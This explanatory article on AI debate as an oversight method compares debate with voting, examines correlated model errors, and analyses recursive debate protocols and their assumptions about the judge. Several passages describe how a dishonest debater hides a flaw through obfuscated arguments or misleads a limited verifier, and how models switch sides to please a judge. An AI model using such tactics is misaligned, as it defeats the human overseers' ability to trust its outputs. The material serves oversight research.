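- N is the share on which no model starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these on which discussion finds it anyway.
- V is the share on which the majority is right, and L is the fraction of these that discussion spoils.

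For the three independent models above, H is 18.9%, N is 2.7% and V is 78.4%. A discussion that corrected half of the cases in H would raise accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, but it would lose that gain if it also changed 12% of the correct majority answers to wrong ones.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, discussion among copies of the older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over the vote. With the newer Qwen3-4B and an equal budget, a vote among twenty answers averaged 71.6% accuracy across eight sets of questions, while a discussion among four copies averaged 74.8%. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 morality questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. The average gain on the other seven sets was only 0.8 points.

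Mixing model families is a way to increase H, because different models should know different things. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and Llama3.1-70B, choosing one of them at random each time a participant had to speak. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
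| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing two models gains 2.7 to 8.2% over the average of the two. Compared with using only the better model, mixing gains about 2 points with two of the methods, gains almost nothing with ChatEval, and loses 1.7 points with AgentVerse. The table doesn't include a vote between the two models, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from discussion or from having two models. On the seven benchmarks where self-consistency applies, the best mixed discussion averaged 80.0%, while GPT-4o-mini voting with itself averaged 80.4%.

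Another way to improve the balance is to hold a discussion only when the first answers disagree. Skipping discussion when the models agree saves money and protects right answers, which discussion could only spoil. It leaves shared errors uncorrected, but in those cases no model has a better answer to offer. Judged debate may do better on shared errors, because its rules can require a critic to look for faults even when every model agrees.

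### Errors that models share

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore bring less variety than it seems to.

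Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for all the models. In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared models on 27,842 questions. Typical agreement was about 0.50 on a scale where 0 means chance, but once Zinner allowed for each question's difficulty, the remaining correlation was close to zero. Which developer made a model also had almost no relation to its pattern of failures, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. If difficulty is the main cause, using models from different developers will not help much, but a stronger critic or new evidence, such as the result of running a program, might.

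*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., December 2026) tested whether a varied panel gives independent opinions. The study had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the human reviews. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans did, but all eight together scored papers only as accurately as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. The eight models' pooled reviews still omitted 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

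Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The errors also carried over to the final decision. When nine models acted as adjudicators, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored the reviews' independence and improved the panel's scores.

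Human reviews are an imperfect standard. Some of the weaknesses the models missed may have been trivial or mistaken, and the main measure excluded credit for problems that only the models noticed. The correlated scoring errors are more troubling, because they make agreement among eight models weaker evidence than it appears.

### Which models, how many, and the vote to beat

The quality of the critic matters more than the number of critics. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 published journal articles, both unaltered and with one planted flaw each. Depending on the model, they detected 17.0% to 60.5% of the planted flaws and recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% to 100% of the unaltered articles. A model that demands major changes to every article doesn't help a judge tell good work from bad, so the tester needs to measure both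 detections and false alarms.

A sensible first choice is the critic with the largest lead over the judge on the pilot sample, regardless of model family. If two candidates have similar leads, the better choice is the one that catches more of the proposer's actual mistakes. That will often be a model from a different family, but the tester can check this on the sample. To add another critic, the tester can pick the one that catches the most errors the current critics miss. Zhao and colleagues chose discussion groups in a similar way, favoring members that made up for one another's weaknesses over those with the highest individual scores, and accuracy improved.

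There is usually little reason to go beyond two or three. If n equally accurate reviewers have errors with correlation ρ, the average of their scores is as accurate as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, three reviewers are worth 1.9 independent ones and eight are worth 2.6. No number of reviewers could be worth more than 3.3.

Whichever models are chosen, the pilot should include a vote that costs as much as the debate. For a finished output such as a program, each vote is a separate verdict to accept or reject it. Elasky and colleagues' full debates cost two to four times as much as a single critique with a judge's verdict, which would pay for at least two to four verdicts from the critic alone. The tester should match the cost in tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), because debaters and judges keep rereading a growing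 transcript.

The vote should use the same instructions as the debate and include the debate's strongest model, and each voter should answer without seeing the others' answers. If the debate mixes model families, the tester should try both a mixed vote and repeated verdicts from the best single model. Beating the models' average, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, is too easy a test. If the debate and the vote perform equally well, the vote is simpler to run, though a person making the final decision may still want to read the arguments.

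## Dividing a large claim into parts a judge can decide

In the debates described so far, the judge could take in the whole dispute, but a judge cannot do that when the output is a very long proof, a large program or a report that rests on hundreds of sources. The proposer can then split its claim into smaller sub-claims. The debaters pick one to argue about, and they repeat the split and the choice until the judge can decide what remains. Whether the verdict on that last sub-claim is evidence about the original claim depends on how the proposer divided the claim and on what the critic knows.

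### Halving the range

Irving and colleagues illustrated the method with a dispute about how many prime numbers lie in a range. Suppose the proposer misjudges one number and claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. To defend the total, the proposer has to split it into counts for two smaller ranges, and it reports 95 primes below 500 and 74 from 500 to 999. The first count is right but the second should be 73, so the critic disputes the second. The proposer then splits that range and reports 37 primes from 500 to 749 and 37 from 750 to 999. The last count should be 36, so the critic disputes it.

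Each exchange halves the range, so ten exchanges reduce 1,000 numbers to one. The proposer might then have to defend the claim that 899 is prime, which the judge can reject after finding that 899 equals 29 × 31. The judge only has to check that the subtotals add up and test one number.

Disputes in ordinary language can narrow similarly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long code change. The critic says one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes one line of the trace, which calls a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

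In both examples the critic knew where the mistake was. In the prime dispute, it had to know the true count for each half at every exchange.

### What ideal debaters could settle

Twenty halvings narrow a million steps to one, and a hundred do the same for about 10³⁰ steps. Irving and colleagues used this kind of shortcut to prove a theorem about a judge with limited time and debaters with unlimited computing power. The judge's working time may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a single model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find.

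If two debaters play perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of each state stays short.

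Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy, since they did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They also pointed out that halving fails for processes that involve chance. If a dishonest proposer simulates 1,000 coin tosses and reports 1,000 heads, the result is absurd, but each toss is plausible on its own, so the critic has no false step to point to.

### How much the judge has to read

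*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge needs to see. It defines debate query complexity as the number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of deciding correctly.

Suppose the disputed computation consists of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic then writes down the position of one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that position, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

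log₂ s + 3

or 13 bits for 1,024 gates and 23 for about a million.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must also read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, can reach at most 2ᵏ different positions, and all n must be within reach. If the judge may choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

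These arguments show that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a fixed hint of polynomial size for each question length.

For a million-bit question, the judge needs to read at least 20 bits. The upper bound rises slowly with the size of the computation, reaching 43 bits for a trillion gates, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 are enough whatever the problem's complexity. The judge can read so little only because the critic has already found the wrong gate, and the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

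### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can often keep the critic from finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They changed the rules several times to stop debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in reasonable time.

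Their recipe for such an argument is simple. Suppose the proposer wants to defend a false claim F. It chooses some statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and neither debater knows which. The proposer can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement that is about 50% likely. After ten rounds, F depends on 1,024 assertions, one of which is false.

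Halving no longer helps, because the critic cannot identify which half to dispute. If it guesses each time, it reaches the false assertion in one debate out of 1,024. Even if the critic is certain that F is false, it may only be able to reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

The judge cannot simply side with a critic who says that an argument contains an error but cannot point to it, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a proposer who vouches for it, and a critic who disputes it. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every step of the flawed argument is true.

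Barnes and Christiano give a second example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number too large to factor by known methods, although a quick test proves that it has factors. A dishonest proposer can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. A critic who could always tell which of these claims was false could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work on a judge, because the critic could explain that searching for factors is unusually hard.

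They were more worried about physics, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied and found no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long: two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. But the evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

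Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument if it is either short enough for the debaters to find any flaw or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. Later protocols build on both possibilities.

### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) took the first route. The proposer writes out every step of its argument, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can check the written steps one by one with about as much work as it took to produce them, so the proposer cannot hide a flaw that only an impossibly long search would find.

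The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. If a model drafted a legal contract, the human would read a small, fixed number of sentences and the critic would read the rest.

The same paper also covers judgments that people disagree about. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. The proposer has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

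The protocol also prevents the trick with the coin tosses. Whenever the process needs a random number, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so a dishonest proposer can no longer choose the outcome.

This version works only if small errors in the judgments do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If the probability attached to every judgment moves by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by less than K points. The number of human judgments grows with K², but for a given K it does not depend on the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments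 grows, but does not offer a practical procedure.

The main limitation is that the proposer must be able to write everything down. In the code example, it would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses the main advantage of division, that the debaters only go into detail where they disagree.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

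In prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer still divides its claim, but the critic estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The proposer then picks one sub-claim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. It gains points if it is right and loses points if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. The debaters divide that sub-claim in turn, and a human judges the last one.

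Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, but one is false and neither debater can find it. The critic claims that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, while the critic still maintains that the conclusion is false. If the proposer picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.1 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 99.9 points in the other. Its average gain is zero, so the proposer no longer benefits from obfuscation.

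A dishonest critic can give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps are true. An honest proposer then gains 0.1 points whichever step it picks, which is too little to prove its case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest proposer only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. When the argument is unstable, an honest critic can still defeat a false claim, but a true claim may also fail.

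The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision has the new definition.

The corrected theorem also guarantees only that honesty is rewarded on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. It shows that a good critic exists for any given proposer, but the proof constructs that critic using the true answers. Nobody can run that method, so training would have to find such a critic another way. The proof also allows the critic's computing needs to grow about eightfold with each additional sub-claim, which is manageable for two or three sub-claims, but with 99 the factor is about 10⁸⁹.

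### Objecting to a fragile division

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The critic may now object to the way the proposer has divided the claim:

1. The proposer divides its claim and says which sub-claims are true. A rule that all parties accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to the proposer's conclusion.
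2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the proposer has to divide and defend that one.
4. When the debaters reach the bottom level, a human decides the remaining sub-claim. The proposer wins if its answer agrees with the human's.

In one of their examples, an AI system has written a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The parties agree to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that two thirds of them, or 66, meet this condition. If there is actually no majority, at most 49 papers meet it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will then expose the error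 with a probability of at least 17/66, slightly more than one in four.

The papers themselves may be too long for the judge to assess. Suppose each of the 99 sub-claims rests on 99 smaller ones in the same way, and each of those on another 99. There are then 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom level. Whenever a claim is false, a randomly chosen sub-claim directly beneath it has at least a one in four chance of being false. If the original claim is false, three random choices, one at each level, therefore have at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false sub-claim at the bottom.

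A single run would usually miss the lie, but the debaters can repeat the procedure with new random choices. After 191 runs, the chance of having caught it at least once is

1 − (63/64)¹⁹¹ ≈ 95%

Each run ends with one human judgment, so the human decides at most 191 sub-claims instead of 970,299.

The saving depends on how many errors it would take to overturn the conclusion. To calculate the sensitivity, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight, in such a way that the weights in any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible. In the example, any such set includes at least 17 of the 66 papers, so a weight of 1/17 for each of the 66 is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The critic then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. These are the results for several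 divisions into 99 parts:

| Rule and answers | Fewest errors that overturn the conclusion | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, 99 said to be true | 50 | 2.0 | at least 1 in 2 |
| Majority needed, 66 said to be true | 17 | 3.9 | at least 1 in 3.9 |
| Majority needed, 50 said to be true | 1 | 50 | at least 1 in 50 |
| All 99 needed, all said to be true | 1 | 99 | at least 1 in 99 |

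When a claim is correct only if every part is correct, as a causal graph is correct only if every edge is, the sensitivity equals the number of parts. With 99 necessary parts at each of three levels, a run might have only one chance in 970,299 of finding the error. A 95% chance of finding it would then take about 2.9 million runs, roughly three times as many judgments as checking every bottom sub-claim once.

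Dividing a claim into two necessary parts has a sensitivity of only 2, but ten levels of halving multiply this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Random checking is then again no better than picking one of the 1,000 steps blindly. Dividing a fragile argument into smaller pieces therefore doesn't make it easier to check unless the critic knows where to look.

Where possible, a proposer should support its claim with overlapping evidence, so that no single error decides the outcome. Some claims do not allow this, as with a mathematical proof, which normally fails if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for such parts and using debate for the less exact ones. If a claim has only a few dozen necessary parts, the judge can decide them all.

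The protocol of Li and colleagues improves on the 2025 protocol. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false. But the guarantee assumes the agreed rule is correct. If most of the published papers could be sound and the statistical assumption still be wrong, no number of checks on the papers would reveal the error.

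The critic only does a calculation and makes a random choice, so a short program could replace it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, had already shown that one debater can be enough. They object that debate requires two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their protocols, a single model proves its claim to a judge who makes spot checks. If the conclusion would survive any errors in up to a fraction ε of the human judgments, the version that needs the fewest judgments uses a number proportional to 1/ε. They suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They also cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model method can work efficiently for every claim, because some claims depend on every judgment being right.

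### What the theorems assume about the judge

All these protocols treat human judgment as a black box, so the debaters and the judge can use people's answers but not how people reach them. They also assume that the answers are right. The 2023 protocol allows for random disagreement between people, but it still treats the overall share of raters who agree as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the human is wrong about some questions.

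Small error rates matter because the protocols depend on rare events. Suppose the judge in the majority example gets a random 1% of bottom sub-claims wrong. A proposer who gives only correct answers would then lose at least one of the 191 runs about 85% of the time, so it would no longer make sense to reject a claim after a single loss.

The judge could count the losses instead. An honest proposer would lose about 1% of runs, and a dishonest one at least 2.5%. By a rough calculation, the judge would need about 800 runs to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. The same problem arises if the judge is perfect but the honest proposer gets 1% of the bottom sub-claims wrong. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, more runs will not help.

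Misjudgments can do even more damage when debaters are still learning from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, compared debate with ordinary learning from labelled examples, where each wrong label adds roughly one mistake. They constructed debate problems that a learner could master with d mistakes under a perfect judge, but where k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. They also found problems with a winning strategy that debaters never learn when they play against each other, but would learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated.

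Even with a perfect judge, there is a limit to what a better protocol could achieve. Li and colleagues proved that if every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are d levels, and the bottom questions are all different, then a procedure with an error rate of at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

answers from the black box. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58 answers, so the 191 runs are within a factor of about three of the best possible. If all 99 parts are necessary at each level, the minimum is about 873,000.

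The bound applies to the critic's and judge's questions combined, counting each of the critic's predictions of what a human would say as a question. If the critic checks all 970,299 sub-claims itself, the human's share can fall to one, as in the 2023 protocol. To use fewer questions in total, a protocol would need some knowledge of human judgment beyond its answers. Classical proof methods do this for computer programs by using the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, but they leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge would be enough.

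## Setting the rules of the exchange

After choosing the models and dividing the claim, the tester has to decide how the debaters will argue. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate method and find that researchers mostly follow convention instead of comparing the alternatives. The evidence on the main choices is therefore uneven, but enough to suggest a starting point.

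### Assigned or free sides

The tester can tell each debater which side to defend, or let the critic examine the output and decide whether to object. If the tester assigns sides, the judge hears a case against every output, including the correct ones.

Assigning sides can also exaggerate debate's advantage over consultancy, because a judge who believes every consultant will then be right only half the time. If the consultants defended their own answers and 80% of those were right, the same judge would be right 80% of the time. If debate led the judge to the right answer 76% of the time, it would beat consultancy by 26 points when the consultants' sides were assigned and lose by 4 points when they chose their own. Letting consultants choose is closer to everyday use, but assigning sides still matters to anyone who fears that a model will deliberately argue for wrong answers.

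A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, made a similar point about their free critic. The reader argued that a critic that may agree with the proposer is just "a scaffolded grader" (a grading model with some extra structure around it), and that oversight research needs to test real opponents. The reply accepted that the format was not adversarial. A good grader may be enough to catch ordinary errors, but a tester who suspects that the critic would deliberately let a bad output pass needs an opponent that has to object.

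Each debater can instead defend its own answer, but then both can be wrong. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the debaters' answers did at least as well as those who also read arguments. When both answers were wrong, the judges tended to endorse an argument that sounded plausible. The judge should therefore be able to reject all the answers.

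Letting a model choose which side to defend has its own risk, because it may choose the side the judge prefers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's own view on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They then described a judge who would probably disagree with that view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without the description. A critic that is free to choose its side should therefore know nothing about the opinions of the judge or the user.

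The models won more often when they defended their own views. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments, it rated the ones that went against the writer's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported, so a polished argument is poor evidence that the debater would have chosen that side. Carro and colleagues could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers. The judge also picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on the same question, regardless of who was arguing, so the models may have won more often with their own views partly because the judge shared them.

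Testers can use outputs with known labels to check whether they were wrong to assign the critic a side or to leave it free to agree. If a critic with an assigned side invents faults in correct outputs and the judge believes them, the critic should be free to agree. If a free critic approves many wrong outputs, the tester can require it to state its strongest objection before it decides. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) offers a compromise in which each debater has an assigned side but is instructed to adopt its opponent's valid points.

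### Speaking at once or in turn

In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's statements after seeing only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, one debater speaks first and the other can reply in the same round, so the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word.

Carro and colleagues ran 290 sequential debates for each of six pairs of models, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 debates per pair. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than that (at least about 163 debates, or 56%). They concluded that the judge favours whoever speaks second.

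The result may have another explanation, because the design does not separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of choosing a side badly. The first speaker was always the model that had chosen its side after reading about a judge with opposing views. It therefore often defended a view it did not hold in order to please that judge, although the real judge had been told to be objective. In those debates, the second speaker got the side that the first had originally preferred, and that the judge may have preferred too. Each model opened some of the debates, but that does not remove the problem. A cleaner test would assign the sides at random and vary only the order.

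In group discussion, by contrast, the advantage goes to the first speaker. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model and two copies of a weaker one through four rounds of discussion and took the majority answer. When the strong and weak models started with different answers and the group adopted one of them, the strong model's answer prevailed in 79.8% of cases if it spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The group's overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

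The difference probably arises because later speakers in a discussion can adopt what they have just read, whereas in a judged debate their role is to attack it. Instructions to be agreeable made the problem worse. When the strong model spoke last and had such instructions, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, while instructions to be less agreeable raised it by 1.6 points. A tester who lets debaters concede should therefore avoid encouraging them to do so.

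In a debate check, the critic speaks second because the output already exists when the critic starts. If the debate ends after the proposer replies, the proposer has the last word. To remove that advantage, both can write closing statements at the same time, and the judge can read the statements in both orders. Sequential statements can't be reordered this way, because a reply would come before the point it answers.

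Reading both orders doubles the number of verdicts, but it shows how much order matters. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) used the same kind of check in a system that compares two answers to a question. A single AI juror reached the same verdict in both orders 81.7% of the time, while the majority of five jurors with different assigned personas did so 94.8% of the time. When the two verdicts differ, the tester should treat the case as undecided. If that happens often, or if the last speaker wins more often than the labels justify on labelled outputs, the order needs to change.

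### How many rounds

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added no measurable benefit for finished outputs. D3 compares a one-round debate with a multi-round one. In the one-round version, three advocates defend each answer independently, and the system merges their arguments into one case. In the multi-round version, one advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds, and a judge gives scores and comments after each. In both, five jurors then read the transcript and vote.

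GPT-4-Turbo played every role, so the jurors were no weaker than the advocates. These are the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, with human preferences as the standard:

| Method | Agreement with people | Tokens per comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no advocates | 72.5% | 850 | $0.09 |
| Three advocates per answer, one round | 85.1% | 3,050 | $0.31 |
| One advocate per answer, several rounds | 86.3% | 4,650 | $0.47 |

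Each additional verdict that agrees with people costs about $1.75 when moving from a single judge to the one-round version, and about $13 when moving from the one-round to the multi-round version. Harrasse and colleagues recommend the one-round version by default and the multi-round version for close or high-stakes cases. They state that the multi-round version costs 4.65 times as much as a single judge, but the token counts in their table give about 5.5 times.

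Most of the improvement seems to come from the jury, not the debate. A single juror without a persona agreed with people 72.5% of the time, the same as the judge who heard no advocates. If that juror also read the advocates' arguments, as the design implies, the arguments alone did not improve agreement. Using five jurors raised agreement to 81.3%, and giving them personas, such as an ethics professor and a business owner, raised it to 85.1%. None of the four rival methods was a simple vote among judges who saw no arguments. On coding, mathematics and factual questions, the personas added only 0.5 points, so they help little with checking facts.

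Harrasse and colleagues also present a theorem that giving each answer several advocates widens the score gap between the better and the worse answer. They assume that arguments for the better answer tend to score higher, and that each answer gets the score of its best argument. The conclusion does not follow in general, because extra advocates also give the wrong answer more chances of getting a high-scoring argument. Suppose every argument for the right answer scores 8, while arguments for the wrong answer score 8 half the time and 0 otherwise. With one advocate each, the average gap is 4 points. With three each, the wrong answer has a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one argument that scores 8, and the average gap shrinks to 1 point.

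### When to stop

A debate can run for a fixed number of rounds, until the judge is satisfied, or until further rounds stop making a difference. The multi-round version of D3 stops when the gap between the two scores stabilizes or the debate uses up its token budget. Of 1,200 evaluations, 58% stopped by the second round, and the rule used 40% fewer tokens than always running five rounds. When Harrasse and colleagues forced the debates to continue, only 6% of the verdicts changed, mostly in near-ties.

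*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a panel of LLM judges discuss a case until the pattern of their votes no longer changes much. It measures the change with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

A simplified example shows how this works. Three judges review 100 outputs, and the table gives the number of outputs that received each number of votes to accept:

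| Round | No votes | One vote | Two votes | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 19 | 30 |

Between the first two rounds, the share of outputs with no votes rises from 20% to 30%, and the share with two votes or fewer falls from 80% to 70%. The statistic is the largest change in any cumulative share, which here is 0.10. Between the second and third rounds it is 0.01, so the judges can stop. Hu and colleagues apply the test to a fitted mixture of beta-binomial distributions rather than to raw counts. This model allows the probability of a correct vote to differ between questions and to change over time.

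The reported accuracy is higher than with a majority vote. But the rule detects only that the votes have settled, and they can settle on a wrong verdict. With a single judge, the tester would have to track something else, such as the judge's stated confidence.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) builds on the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in a 1947 book. Wald's test adds up evidence as it arrives and stops once the evidence is strong enough for either conclusion. Suppose right and wrong outputs are equally common and each independent verdict is right 70% of the time. A vote to accept then multiplies the odds that the output is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a vote to reject divides them by the same number. A tester who tolerates a 5% error rate can stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, which takes a lead of four votes. Repeated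 verdicts on the same debate are not independent, though, so counting them this way would make the tester overconfident.

Whatever the stopping rule, a debate should end only after both sides have had the same number of turns. Otherwise, a judge who ends the debate once convinced gives an advantage to whoever spoke last. Testers can check the rule by letting some debates with known answers run one round longer. The debates are stopping too early if the extra round often corrects the verdict, and running too long if it mostly repeats earlier arguments or turns right verdicts into wrong ones.

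### Evidence the judge can rely on

Quotations are the simplest evidence to check. The debater marks the quoted words, a program searches for them in the source, and the judge sees whether it found an exact match. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges without access to the source did best with verified quotations alone.

Matching a quotation to the source proves only that the words occur there. If a manual reads "the valve is safe to open once the pressure has fallen", a debater can quote "the valve is safe to open" and pass the check. The program should show the judge the whole sentence and the ones around it, and the opponent should be able to quote from the same passage. If wrong verdicts often rest on genuine but misleading quotations, the judge needs more context.

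For a computer program, the strongest objection is an input on which it fails. The critic should state the input, the result it expects and the reason for expecting it, and the tester's software should run the program. Running the program would have settled the dispute in the earlier transcript where the critic misreported the output for the input 0 and the judge accepted the faulty program. The debaters could still disagree about the correct result, but that is a much smaller question. A program that passes a few tests may still be wrong.

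The instructions in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* put such decisive tests first and verified quotations second, and they penalize repetition and unsupported claims. Rules like these separate a structured exchange from free-form debate, which Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

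The judge will still be unable to check some claims, such as appeals to expert knowledge. The tester can ban them, label them as unverified, or have an outside expert or tool check a few. The last option can backfire, according to the title of an online post about an experiment with honest and dishonest debaters, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*. For example, a dishonest debater could make nine true claims that are easy to check and one false claim that is hard to check. After the nine pass, the judge trusts the false one too. The opponent should therefore choose which claims to check, and a passed check should count only for the claim it covers. If the judge's explanations often cite unverified claims as decisive, the tester should divide those claims further or send them to someone who can settle them.

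### Length limits

AI judges tend to favour longer arguments, a bias that *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists alongside preferences for certain positions and for flattery. A word limit stops a debater from winning by writing more, and it also leaves less room for an obfuscated argument. Carro and colleagues allowed about 200 words per turn in their 2025 experiment and 100 in their 2026 experiment. Neither number comes from a comparison of different limits.

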